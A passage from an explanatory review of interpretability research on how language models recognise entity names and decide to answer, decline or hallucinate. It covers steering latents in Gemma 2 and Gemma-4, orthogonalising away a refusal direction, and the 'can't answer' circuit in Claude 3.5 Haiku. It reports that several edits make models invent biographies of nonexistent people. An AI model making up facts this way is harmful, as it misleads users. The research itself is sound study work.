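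Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, tried to separate the two kinds of failure. In what they call enrichment hallucinations, the early and middle MLPs add much less relevant information to the name than they do for correct answers. In extraction hallucinations, the MLPs add plenty of relevant information, but later attention fails to select the right answer.

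Their extraction hallucinations show that missing facts can't account for every error. Some of these errors could occur because a recognition signal lowers attention to a name even when its representation contains the facts, although a head can also attend strongly to the name and pick out the wrong fact. They also found that extraction requires enrichment. When the MLPs add too little, later heads have more trouble filtering out irrelevant attributes, so a failure that shows up in the attention heads may have begun in the MLPs.

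Giving an unfamiliar name the key of a familiar one, while keeping its own value, could separate the explanations. If a recognition signal suppresses stored facts, the model should then give some correct answers. If the name has no facts attached, the heads would attend to it but the model would still guess. Giving a familiar name an unfamiliar name's key would show how much recall depends on the difference between the keys. The key swaps in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* are the closest experiment, but they exchange keys between factual and counterfactual prompts, not between familiar and unfamiliar names.

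More recent studies have mostly weakened the link between attention and accuracy. Cheang and colleagues classed some errors, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, as dependent on the name, so by definition these errors rely on attention to it. But in a separate test, where the researchers corrupted the vectors at the name, the name-dependent errors again behaved like correct answers, while errors that made little use of the name changed much less.

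Attention to a name therefore seems to show that the model is retrieving something associated with it, whether or not the association is true. This could reflect a recognition signal, since Obama is a recognised name, but it could equally reflect heads attending to names associated with many facts.

Cheang and colleagues found slightly shorter vectors at the name for errors of the second kind. This difference in length can't lower attention directly, because normalisation removes it before the model computes its keys. But it may be a sign that the early layers added less to the name, as the missing-facts explanation would predict.

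Some newer results connect attention with correct answers, but none shows that one causes the other. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) compares correct and incorrect runs in six models and finds that correct runs pay more attention to the words that constrain the answer. The highest correlation in each model is between 0.35 and 0.43. The paper does not claim that the attention causes the difference. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) compares attention to people's names in a model further trained on new facts about them and in a model further trained only on facts it already knew. It proposes adding a few known facts late in training to restore the attention and reduce false answers. Training on those facts also changes much else in the model, so the restored attention may not be what reduces false answers.

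For obscure facts, missing knowledge is probably a larger problem than low attention to the name. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, a language model that has no attention. Both have 2.8 billion parameters and the same training data. Each answered only 3 of 200 questions about obscure facts correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182. If low attention to unfamiliar names were the main cause of these failures, Mamba would probably have done better. But with scores this close to zero, the comparison could easily miss a smaller contribution from attention.

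Che and Li compared common and rare names using facts that the model certainly has. Copying the whole residual stream at the entity token from a prompt with a game's common name into one with its rare abbreviation restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, but copying only the known-entity latent's value restored none of it. They measured accuracy, not attention, and the whole residual stream would include any recognition signal that the latent misses. Still, the most natural reading is that the abbreviation fails to bring up the facts about the game in the first place.

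## Steering a chat model between answering and declining

In the attention experiments, researchers gave models sentences to complete, so a model could only supply a fact or a guess. A chat model can also decline to answer a question. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the two recognition latents affect this choice in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by counting knowledge refusals.

### Adding the latents

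They used 100 questions about unknown entities and reported the results separately for players, films, cities and songs. As the model read each question, they added a latent's direction to the residual stream at the entity token and at the end-of-instruction tokens, which follow the question and mark the end of the user's turn. They used separate validation questions to choose the strength α, which was between 400 and 550. This makes the added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. To count refusals, they searched the answers for stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

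Without steering, the model declined some questions about each of the four kinds of entity. Adding the unknown-entity latent raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% for every kind. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, so the latent can cause refusals even for names the model recognises.

Adding the known-entity latent lowered refusals only slightly, which suggests that it rarely turned a refusal into an answer. It did so in one case, when the model was asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The unedited model declined to answer, but with the latent added it made up an answer.

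The known-entity latent had less room to make a difference. When Che and Li repeated the experiment in 2026, the unsteered model declined 33% of questions about unknown entities, so steering could have added 67 percentage points but removed only 33. (They too found a large effect from the unknown-entity latent at high strength, but little effect within its natural range.)

Steering with the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, even though the model declines most questions about unknown entities. A shortage of refusals to remove therefore can't be the whole explanation for why this steering fails. Steering with the unknown-entity latent did increase refusals. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B, with weaker effects than in the 2B model. Their evidence that steering can cause refusals is therefore much stronger than their evidence that it can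 prevent them.

To control for the side effects of adding such a long vector, the researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. They plotted the average number of refusals alongside the other results but don't give the figures in the text.

They also published the model's answers, at many steering strengths, to a question about where Leo Barnhorst was born. Barnhorst is a player unknown to Gemma 2 2B.

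| Strength α | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | Declines, citing a lack of real-time information |
| 400 | Declines, having found no information on him |
| 500 | Describes him as a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Declines |
| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling of the name |
| 800 to 1,000 | Stray characters, then a soccer player called "Leo Barnhart" |
| 1,100 | Connects "Leo Barnhart" with baseball |
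| 1,200 | Stray text, then declines |

For this question, the model starts refusing at an α somewhere between 100 and 200. More steering doesn't always produce more refusal, since at 500, within the researchers' chosen range, the model made a claim about the player instead of declining. One name is too few to locate a threshold, but the answers show that near-total refusal in the main experiment depended on choosing a suitable α.

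The same latents also change how much later attention heads attend to the name, but the refusals may not depend on this. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied refusals of harmful requests in *What Drives Representation Steering?* and found that steering lost only about 9% of its performance when they held all attention scores fixed.

### Removing a direction from the weights

Ferrando and colleagues also tried the opposite edit and took the unknown-entity direction away. They used weight orthogonalisation, which changes the model's weights once, before it runs. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they computed

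W_new = W − W dᵀ d

Here d is the latent's direction, written as a row of numbers and scaled to length 1. Each row w of the matrix is a vector that the model can add to the residual stream, and the formula replaces it with

w_new = w − (w · d) d

The dot product w · d measures how far w points along d, and the formula subtracts that multiple of d from w. For example, if w = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), then w · d = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and w_new = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new row is at right angles to d, so adding it to the residual stream no longer changes the stream's component along d.

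With these weights, Gemma 2 2B refused far fewer questions about unknown entities. Llama 3.1 8B also refused fewer. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the direction plays a crucial role in knowledge refusal.

This is stronger evidence than steering in one respect, because the result can't be a reaction to an oversized vector when none was added. If the model could decline just as well without the direction, refusals should have stayed about the same.

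However, orthogonalisation removes the direction at every layer and every token, including the tokens of the answer. The drop could come from losing a signal at the name, or from losing something that later layers write along the same direction when they produce the words of a refusal. The autoencoder also has far more latents than the residual stream has dimensions, so many latents must partly overlap with d, and the edit weakens them too. The random latents in the experiment are a control only for adding a vector. Orthogonalising against a few random directions would show how much of the drop is specific to d.

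### Asking the model whether it knows a name

Whether a model declines a question is an indirect sign of whether it recognises a name. Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model directly, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", and repeated the question with other names and kinds of entity. They subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes", so a positive result means that "Yes" was more likely than "No". This time they steered only the entity token.

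Adding the unknown-entity latent to questions about known entities lowered the difference. Adding the known-entity latent to questions about unknown entities raised it only slightly. The researchers compared both with a random latent at the same strength. They found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B.

The unsteered model already leaned towards "yes" for unknown entities, and the known-entity latent pushed it further towards that wrong answer. A model can evidently carry a signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer "yes" when asked whether it knows the name. The latents have some effect on these answers, but in ordinary use the effect is too weak to make them reliable.

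### What transfers from the base model

Ferrando and colleagues found these latents in the base version of Gemma 2, using autoencoders trained on that version, and did not use refusals in the search. A search in the chat model might have found only a direction that represents declining. If a chat model declines questions about unfamiliar players, any such direction will also separate familiar players from unfamiliar ones.

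The steering works, so the direction must have survived fine-tuning well enough to affect the chat model's later layers, and one of its effects is to make the model decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism the base model already had. On this view, the model learns to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and fine-tuning then connects that distinction to refusal.

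The experiment supports the idea that the signal existed before fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning's role in linking that signal to refusals, because the researchers measured refusals only in the chat model. The base model might already have linked unfamiliar names to phrases such as "I don't know" to some extent, since its training text presumably contains many people saying so. Applying the same steering to both models on the same questions would show how much of the link fine-tuning added.

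In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that takes in both models' activations at once. The models share one set of latents, but each latent has two directions, one for reconstructing the base model's activations and one for the chat model's. If the base direction has almost zero length and the chat direction doesn't, the latent seems to be specific to the chat model.

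The usual way of training crosscoders makes many latents look specific to the chat model when they aren't. It penalises the length of the directions, which can shrink the base model's direction to zero even when the base model uses the concept. Minder and colleagues avoided most of these errors by instead limiting how many latents can be active. They worked at layer 13, where the known-entity latent is also found.

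Among the latents specific to the chat model, Minder and colleagues found several related to refusal, each with its own triggers, and others for false statements by the user and for "knowledge boundaries". So fine-tuning may have added new components for declining as well as new uses for old ones. But the method can't distinguish a latent that fine-tuning created from an existing one that now activates on different inputs. They also cite a range of earlier work in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted what was already there.

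The results are compatible if an old recognition signal now feeds into newer components that produce refusals. This seems plausible, but neither study traces such a connection.

Minder and colleagues also found that 40% of the chat-specific latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. In another test, they ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, except at template tokens, where they used the chat model's own. This brought the output about as close to normal chat behaviour as adding the more chat-specific half of the tested latents did.

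Ferrando and colleagues steered the end-of-instruction tokens, which are part of the chat template. Their edit therefore added a signal for unfamiliar names at positions that hold no name, where much of the chat-specific processing seems to happen. Some of the near-100% refusal rate may come from disturbing that processing rather than from changing how the model processes the name. Steering only the entity token, as in the "Are you sure you know" test, tests recognition more cleanly.

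### Varying the dose in Gemma-4

Brzezinka's study of Polish names tests steering at 13 strengths on Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the twelve models that Brzezinka describes as declining without steering. Gemma-4-12B, the largest Gemma model in the study, declined in 533 of 1,200 answers about real entities and 246 of 400 about invented ones. The largest models from the other three families never declined in 1,600 answers each.

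The experiment used 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka averaged the model's activations in layer 30 at the end of the question, separately for well-known athletes and for all the others. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a familiarity direction d, which Brzezinka scaled to length 1 and added as follows:

h ← h + α · rms(h) · d, with rms(h) = ‖h‖ / √3840

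Here h is the residual stream, ‖h‖ is its length, and 3,840 is its number of entries. The added vector is therefore |α| / √3840, or about |α| / 62, times as long as the residual stream. That is 13% of the residual stream's length at α = 8 and 39% at α = −24. Both are much smaller than the roughly 200% used in Gemma 2, but Brzezinka added the vector at every position, including each token of the answer as the model generated it.

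A positive α pushes a name towards "familiar" and a negative one towards "unfamiliar". The table gives the share of athletes for whom the model declined to answer.

| Athletes | No steering | Towards familiar, α = 8 | Towards unfamiliar, α = −24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure | 0.81 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | not reported |

For obscure and invented athletes together, the refusal rate fell from 0.73 to 0.00. It changed steadily with steering strength between those two values, which makes the effect harder to attribute to a lucky choice of one strength. When the model stopped declining, it invented fluent biographies instead, and the share of coherent answers about these athletes rose from 0.27 to 1.00.

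Brzezinka repeated the extreme settings with five randomly sampled answers per athlete and got nearly the same rates. Every answer steered along the familiarity direction passed the automatic checks for empty, repetitive, non-Polish or garbled text.

Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal in Polish, but they broke the text in 39% to 100% of answers, depending on the steering strength. At the strengths where the familiarity direction moved the refusal rate to 0 or 1, every answer from the random directions failed the checks.

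This shows that not every vector of that length causes refusals. It is weaker evidence that familiarity in particular is responsible, because a model that produces garbled text can't give a recognisable refusal. A fairer control would be a direction that leaves the text coherent, such as the average difference between two groups of equally famous athletes from different sports. Brzezinka acknowledges that random directions are a coarse control and that the familiarity direction may also encode popularity, the form of the name, or whether the person is real.

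The familiarity direction removed every refusal in this experiment, whereas the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 removed only a few. The direction may work better because a difference between averages can combine many parts of the recognition signal, while a single latent captures one. But Brzezinka also steered while the model was writing its answer, and used a newer, larger model, so we can't tell from the two studies which of these differences matters.

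The results come from a single-author preprint and cover one model and one kind of entity. Each group had 42 athletes, and the unsteered rate of 0.24 for well-known athletes has a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.39. Brzezinka also tested the direction on the same athletes used to derive it. Directions derived from only some of the athletes separated the rest about equally well, so the direction doesn't seem to depend on particular names. However, Brzezinka did not repeat the steering on new athletes.

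### A separate refusal direction in late layers

Before steering, Brzezinka checked whether familiarity predicted which athletes the model would decline to describe. Among well-known athletes, familiarity, measured by how activity spreads across the MLP neurons, predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.955. Among obscure and invented athletes, the middle-layer signal reached only about 0.6, which is hard to distinguish from guessing, while activity in late layers reached 0.96 to 0.98.

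This suggested that a later part of the model represents the decision to decline. Brzezinka therefore computed a refusal direction at layer 44 by taking the average activation for unfamiliar athletes the model declined to answer about and subtracting the average for unfamiliar athletes it answered about. This direction is nearly at right angles to the familiarity direction (cosine −0.14), so the two are distinct. The cosine is still well outside the range expected for random pairs of directions, and its negative sign makes sense if familiarity makes the model slightly less likely to decline.

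Steering away from refusal at layer 44, with α = −12, lowered the refusal rate from 0.81 to 0.40 for obscure athletes and from 0.64 to 0.31 for invented ones. Steering towards refusal raised the rate by only 0.05 to 0.07 for these groups and had no effect on the rate for well-known athletes.

Brzezinka points out that the model already refused often for unfamiliar athletes, which left little room for an increase. That can't explain the result for well-known athletes, whom the model declined to describe only 24% of the time. Perhaps the decision is mostly complete by layer 44, so steering that late can disrupt a refusal but can't start one. Or the direction may reflect what separates refusals from answers only among unfamiliar names, which it was derived from.

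Steering along the familiarity direction removed all refusals for unfamiliar athletes. Brzezinka had expected no effect, because familiarity barely predicted refusals among them. Steering along a direction can therefore control a behaviour even when the direction's ordinary values barely predict when that behaviour occurs. To show that Gemma-4's own familiarity signal contributes to its refusals, Brzezinka would need to steer only at the end of the question, on athletes not used to find the direction, or trace the effect through later layers.

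Something besides familiarity affects when Gemma-4-12B declines. It declined in 52% to 64% of answers about real athletes, writers and musicians, but in only 3% of answers about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a cautious policy about biographies, in addition to the recognition signal. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models also distinguish real names from invented ones internally, yet they never declined. No one has tested whether steering along a familiarity direction could make them decline.

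## The default "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Steering can push a chat model towards answering or declining, but it doesn't show which parts of the model normally link an unfamiliar name to a refusal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this link in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They propose that the model declines by default in a dialogue and that recognising a name suppresses this default. Their evidence comes mainly from two nearly identical questions, one about Michael Jordan and one about Michael Batkin, who doesn't exist.

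### One name in two formats

Haiku continues the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. When a user asks it "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word", it apologises and says it can't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku in the first case as operating as a base model, meaning only that they left out the labels marking the human's and the Assistant's turns. The weights are apparently the same in both cases, so fine-tuning did not remove the tendency to guess. Whether the model guesses seems to depend partly on the dialogue format, but the comparison doesn't isolate the format because one prompt is an unfinished sentence and the other is a question.

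In a separate study of harmful requests, the same researchers found very few refusal features in transcoders trained only on pretraining text. This fits the idea that fine-tuning creates many of the mechanisms the model uses to decline requests. But pretraining text probably contains few examples of an assistant refusing a request, so a transcoder trained on it might miss refusal features that the model has.

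### The graph behind the apology

Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features across all layers. Lindsey and colleagues grouped features with related meanings by hand, so a label such as "can't answer" stands for several features.

They built the Batkin graph by tracing back from "I", the first token of the apology. Fine-tuning has taught Claude to begin refusals with "I apologize", so the probability of "I" is a good measure of whether the model is about to decline. The graph contains two competing paths:

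1. Features related to sport activate features that promote the name of a sport.
2. "Can't answer" features promote "I".

The second path is much stronger. The unedited model starts a refusal with a probability of 99.7%, while chess, the likeliest sport, gets 0.01%.

The "can't answer" features fire on text where the Assistant says it has too little information or where it corrects or questions the premise of a question, so they cover more than refusals due to missing knowledge. For example, a question about the present king of France might activate them, even though the model has learned that France has no king.

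In the Batkin graph, these features receive input from features that fire on almost any dialogue between a human and the Assistant, and from a group of unknown-name features. The unknown-name features receive input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a feature for first names in general.

The label "unknown name" is uncertain, because these features in Haiku may respond to any surname unless something suppresses them. They fire consistently on last names, and the researchers labelled them based on their role in the graph. Ferrando and colleagues instead chose their unknown-entity latent in Gemma by comparing how often it fired on known and unknown entities.

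### The graph for Michael Jordan

Asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball" with 99.9% probability. An attribution graph generally can't explain why a feature stayed inactive, so Lindsey and colleagues used the Batkin graph to choose which features to examine. They then traced the inputs to the same "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt and found that all of them were inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt.

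The path they describe runs as follows:

1. The name activates features specific to Michael Jordan.
2. These features promote "basketball" and also activate a group of known-answer and known-entity features.
3. The Jordan features and the known-answer group both inhibit the "can't answer" features.
4. The unknown-name features are also suppressed, which removes another input to the refusal.

The known-answer group fires when a user asks the Assistant about people or things it is likely to know about. Lindsey and colleagues consider these features similar to Ferrando and colleagues' known-entity latents. Lindsey and colleagues put knowing an entity and knowing an answer in one group, although Haiku can know an entity without knowing the answer to a question about it, as they found when they asked it for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

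If each feature group's higher activation across the two prompts is set to 100%, the known-answer features are at 100% for Jordan and 28% for Batkin. The unknown-name and "can't answer" features are both at 100% for Batkin and at 10% or less for Jordan. Batkin, an invented name, still partly activates the known-answer features, so recognising a name is a matter of degree.

### What "default" means

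The "can't answer" features are active by default if being in a dialogue is enough to activate them, without any evidence that the model lacks the answer. On this account, the model declines unless it detects that it knows something, so it doesn't have to detect its own ignorance.

A simplified model helps to separate this from the alternative. Suppose the "can't answer" features are active when

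D + U − K > t

where D is the input from dialogue features, U is the input from unknown-name features, K is the inhibition from features for known entities and answers, and t is the threshold for activation. The default account requires D to exceed t without any help from U. In a rival account, D helps but isn't enough, so the features also need a sign that the name is unfamiliar.

The table compares the two accounts using made-up numbers, with t = 1. It assumes that a known name contributes nothing to U and that K is 2 for Jordan.

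| Question | Default account, D = 1.5 | Rival account, D = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| About Michael Batkin | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, active | 0.7 + 1.3 = 2.0, active |
| About Michael Jordan | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, inactive | 0.7 − 2 = −1.3, inactive |
| No name and no familiar topic | 1.5, active | 0.7, inactive |

Both accounts fit the Batkin and Jordan results. In both, D is positive, so an attribution graph would show a positive edge from the dialogue features to the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues rely mainly on this edge when they suggest that the "can't answer" features are active by default for any dialogue. But a positive edge doesn't show that D alone is large enough to activate them.

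The evidence better supports a narrower default that applies to questions about named people. The unknown-name features respond to surnames in general, and their inputs in the graph are the name's tokens and a generic first-name feature. No feature in that path seems to detect a failed attempt to recall facts about Batkin. If that is right, any name pushes the model towards declining unless features for a known person counteract it.

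To test the broader claim, researchers could set the unknown-name features to zero on the Batkin prompt and check whether the model still declines. They could also measure the "can't answer" features at the start of the model's replies to many ordinary requests, including ones for poems or code. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations warned in an August 2025 post that an attribution graph records how a model handled one prompt and doesn't directly reveal a general algorithm.

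### Turning the features up and down

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing groups of features in Haiku itself. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the results, which limited how much they could adjust the explanation afterwards. The table shows the most likely outputs that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports for each change.

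| Question about | Features changed | Strength | Likeliest outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | none | start of a refusal 99.7% |
| Batkin | "can't answer" | −10× | chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | known-answer | +5× | chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, start of a refusal 9% |
| Batkin | unknown-name | −20× | chess 88%, soccer 2%, hockey 2%, start of a refusal 1% |
| Jordan | none | none | basketball 99.9% |
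| Jordan | "can't answer" | +20× | start of a refusal 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | known-answer | −20× | an opening bracket, followed by words such as "Hypothetical" 91%, "No" 5% |
| Jordan | unknown-name | +20× | basketball 99% |

The Batkin results mostly fit the proposed circuit. Raising the known-answer features lowered the other two groups to 13% and 32% of their usual levels, and the model output a sport instead of an apology. This is what we would expect if the recognition signal lets the model answer but doesn't supply the answer. If the edit had also added facts about Michael Jordan, basketball should have been the most likely answer.

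After the edits, chess was the model's top answer in all three experiments, and it was already the most likely sport before any edit. The edits therefore seem to have revealed an existing guess that the refusal had been blocking, although Lindsey and colleagues describe the resulting sport as seemingly random.

The edits also did more than remove the word "I". In the unedited output, "None" and "There" each had a probability of 0.1%, ten times that of chess. Removing "I" and rescaling the rest would have left chess with about 3%. Chess instead rose to between 39% and 88%, which suggests that the edits weakened several ways of declining at once, or strengthened the sports directly.

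On the Jordan prompt, raising the "can't answer" features to 20 times their usual strength made a refusal the most likely output, as expected from the circuit, but "basketball" still had a probability of 34%.

### Results that did not fit

Inhibiting the known-answer features for Jordan should have released the default and produced an apology, but it disrupted the answer without producing one. The model usually began with an opening bracket and continued with "Hypothetical", "Underspecified" or "Playoffs". The first two words suggest uncertainty, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, but "Playoffs" doesn't. Both of the other groups of features became more active, yet the start of a refusal wasn't among the most likely outputs.

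The clearest mismatch was between raising and lowering the unknown-name features. Raising them to +20× on the Jordan prompt left "basketball" at 99% and the "can't answer" features at 8%. The researchers could not get a refusal this way before the intervention broke the model. Lowering the same features on the Batkin prompt reduced the "can't answer" features to 7%, and the model answered "chess".

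The simplified sum can't easily explain both results. In the default account in the table, the unknown-name features contribute 0.5 for Batkin. Multiplying this contribution by −20 gives −10, which turns the "can't answer" features off. Adding +10 on the Jordan prompt should turn them on, because the inhibition there is only 2. For the features to stay off, the inhibition would have to exceed 10.5. Either recognising a famous name inhibits refusal far more than necessary, or the inputs don't combine by simple addition.

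The pattern is also nearly the reverse of that in Gemma 2 2B, where steering with the latents easily caused refusals but rarely prevented them. In Haiku, raising the known-answer features readily made the model answer about Batkin, but raising the unknown-name features never made it refuse to answer about Jordan.

One possible explanation is that features with similar labels represent different things. The unknown-entity latent in Gemma might carry a later signal, closer to Haiku's "can't answer" features, while Haiku's unknown-name features mostly mark surnames. The researchers also made their edits in different places and used different numbers of prompts, so this comparison can't settle the question.

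### How strong the edits were

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they needed strengths quite high compared with the features' values on the original prompts. They conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

If the intervention strengths use the same reference levels as the activations, raising the known-answer features to +5× sets them at five times their level for Michael Jordan, one of the world's best-known athletes. Recognising a less famous person would presumably activate them much less, so the known-answer group is unlikely to stop a refusal by itself on an ordinary prompt.

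In the Jordan graph, features specific to Jordan directly inhibit the "can't answer" features, which also receive less input from the unknown-name features. Both differences could contribute to the effect of recognising a name, and the transcoder may miss other parts of the signal. Recognition as a whole could therefore have a strong effect even if one group of features has a weak effect at its normal strength.

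Strong negative edits can also make a small contributor look essential. Suppose a group of features supplies 5% of the total input to the "can't answer" features. Setting the group to −20× its normal value changes its contribution from 0.05 to −1, which more than cancels the 0.95 from other features. Removing the group would only lower the total from 1 to 0.95. The −20× result for Batkin therefore doesn't show how much a refusal usually depends on the unknown-name features.

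The reported changes in other features are only partly an independent test of the graph, because the researchers held activations at chosen values up to a particular layer and let the model run normally after it. Before that layer, the direct effects of an edit agree with the graph by construction. After it, the effects can differ from the graph's predictions, either because the graph misses a mechanism or because it contains a path that doesn't exist in the real model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important check.

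By that standard, the shift from an apology to "chess" is evidence that these features can influence whether the model declines. The evidence comes from a single invented athlete, although the paper reports a very similar circuit for a question about papers by Josh Batson, one of its authors.

The choice of examples also limits the evidence. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and it presents selected successes. It describes these as existence proofs, meaning that they show a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. We can't tell from the two questions about sport how often Haiku uses this circuit, or how many of its refusals the circuit explains.

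### A persona that doesn't know the answer

Haiku can also say it doesn't know something when it has the answer. In a short case study in Anthropic's August 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Isaac Kauvar gave the model the system prompt "You are a preschool student. Answer directly." and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know, called the question a big maths problem for grown-ups, and suggested playing with blocks. With no system prompt, or with one that made it a graduate student, it correctly simplified the root to 3√3.

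The attribution graph suggests a chain from "preschool student" to features for preschool-age children, and then to features for role-playing as a child. These features raise the activation of "I don't know". Kauvar also found a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved", which acts on the same path.

Neither input alone seems to be enough to make the model decline. The difficulty feature is also active for the graduate student, who answers the question. It is inactive when the preschool persona is asked for the square root of 25, which the persona answers. When Kauvar increased the feature's activation on that easier question, the persona became more likely to decline.

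Kauvar separately tested a role-playing feature by asking the model its age. The unedited model introduced itself as Claude, an AI created by Anthropic. When Kauvar set the feature to three times its usual strength at every position, the model claimed to be five years old. The experiment shows that the feature can change which character the model plays, but it doesn't directly test the path to "I don't know".

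The case study suggests that the decision to decline depends on more than recognition. The question about the square root of 27 doesn't involve an unfamiliar name, and the model can answer it in its usual persona. In the simplified sum, a persona and a judgement of difficulty can add to the push towards declining, even when the model has knowledge that would normally reduce that push.

However, the study doesn't show that the persona's "I don't know" and the apology about Batkin use the same "can't answer" features. A child's cheerful admission reads differently from Claude's usual apology, and the model might produce it mainly by imitating how children talk. Anthropic also asks readers to treat the results in these updates as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

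### Tests in other models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't build attribution graphs for Haiku, because its weights aren't public. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a library that produces them for popular open-weights models. By August, several groups had reimplemented the method.

Lindsey and colleagues report in their joint post that these groups reproduced many of the original findings. For example, when Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas activate before features that promote "Austin". The post's examples don't include the "can't answer" circuit. Lindsey and colleagues also note that the mechanisms found in small models are often less interesting than those in Haiku, and that unexplained error terms frequently prevent researchers from tracing the important paths.

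*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an undated forum post, comes closer to a replication. It applies the open tools to the Jordan and Batkin prompts, but it uses the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has no refusal default to test. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model assigns basketball a probability of 72.8%. For Batkin, the most likely sport is golf, at 12.1%.

A total of 4,697 transcoder features were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. Adding them to the Batkin prompt at their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 8.7%. At twice that strength, the probability reached 12.5% and "basketball" became the most likely answer. At five times normal strength, it fell to 1.6%, and the model's most likely next word was "course".

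The post interprets this as a hallucination caused by recognition features, but the base model was already guessing a sport for Batkin. The features unique to Jordan must also include many that represent basketball, the NBA or other facts about him. The experiment is therefore better evidence that facts about Jordan can transfer to another name than that recognising a name allows the model to answer. In Haiku, the known-answer features made the model name chess, which is much harder to explain as a transfer of facts about Jordan.

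Switching off features from the Jordan prompt gave no support for a circuit specific to recognition. Switching off all 4,697 lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but switching off the same number of random features lowered it by 29.2 on average. The drop may therefore have come from switching off thousands of features, whatever they represented.

The author then removed 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of their invented counterparts. This lowered the answer's probability by 1.8%, compared with 7.0% for removing random features, but the random set contained 535 features, about five times as many. Per feature, the two effects are about the same, so this test doesn't rule out a small role for the shared features, though it suggests that the model doesn't need them to give the answer.

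The post also reports that invented names activate more features than real ones, with 7,035 for the Batkin prompt and 5,804 for the Jordan prompt. Part of this difference could be unrelated to recognition, because invented surnames often split into more tokens and each token has its own active features.

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* lists among its limitations that it used a single base model and only three entities for the interventions. It is mainly useful as a warning about steering strength, since an Arabic version of the same test worked at normal strength but failed at double. The high strengths used in Haiku may be less disruptive because those experiments changed far fewer features, but a fair test needs controls that show the effect of steering an unrelated group of features at +20× or −20×.

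Refusal rates are another reason not to assume that all chat models share Haiku's default. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B declines only a minority of questions about unknown entities, and several of the models in Brzezinka's study never declined. Fine-tuning probably gives some models a much stronger tendency to decline than others. A less likely explanation is that these models also decline by default, but something other than recognition often overrides that default.

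Galeone and colleagues give a more detailed example of a model that detects an invented name without declining. In layer 25, at the end of the question, they found a direction that perfectly separated real names from invented ones. This direction lowered the scores of tokens that begin a refusal, so its direct effect was to make a made-up answer more likely. For "Capital of Norlandia?", the layer strongly promoted "Nor", a fragment of the invented name, mostly through activity outside that direction.

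Their result concerns the direct effect of a direction on the next token late in the model. In Haiku's graph, recognition affects the output indirectly, by inhibiting other features. Both findings can therefore be right, but they show that a signal for unfamiliar names needn't be connected to a refusal.

Later work has nevertheless adopted the general account based on Haiku. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, summarises earlier findings that features for known entities suppress a default refusal circuit, and that interventions can induce both refusals and hallucinations.

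## How the attention effect and the refusal effect are connected

Researchers have mostly studied the attention effect in Gemma 2, using sparse autoencoders, and the refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using transcoders. Ferrando and colleagues report both effects in the Gemma 2 family, but they measured attention while the model completed sentences and counted refusals while the chat version answered questions. They also steered much more strongly, and at more positions, in the refusal tests. Their results therefore don't show whether a drop in attention to a name makes the model decline.

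### Three possible causal orders

If a chat model declines to say which sport an unfamiliar player plays, its failure to recognise the name could have led to the refusal in at least three ways.

1. In series: later heads attend only weakly to the name, so no sport reaches the position where the answer begins. The default refusal stays in place because no fact arrives to suppress it.
2. In parallel: the parts of the model that produce refusals read the recognition signal directly. The signal also changes attention, but the model would decline even if attention stayed the same.
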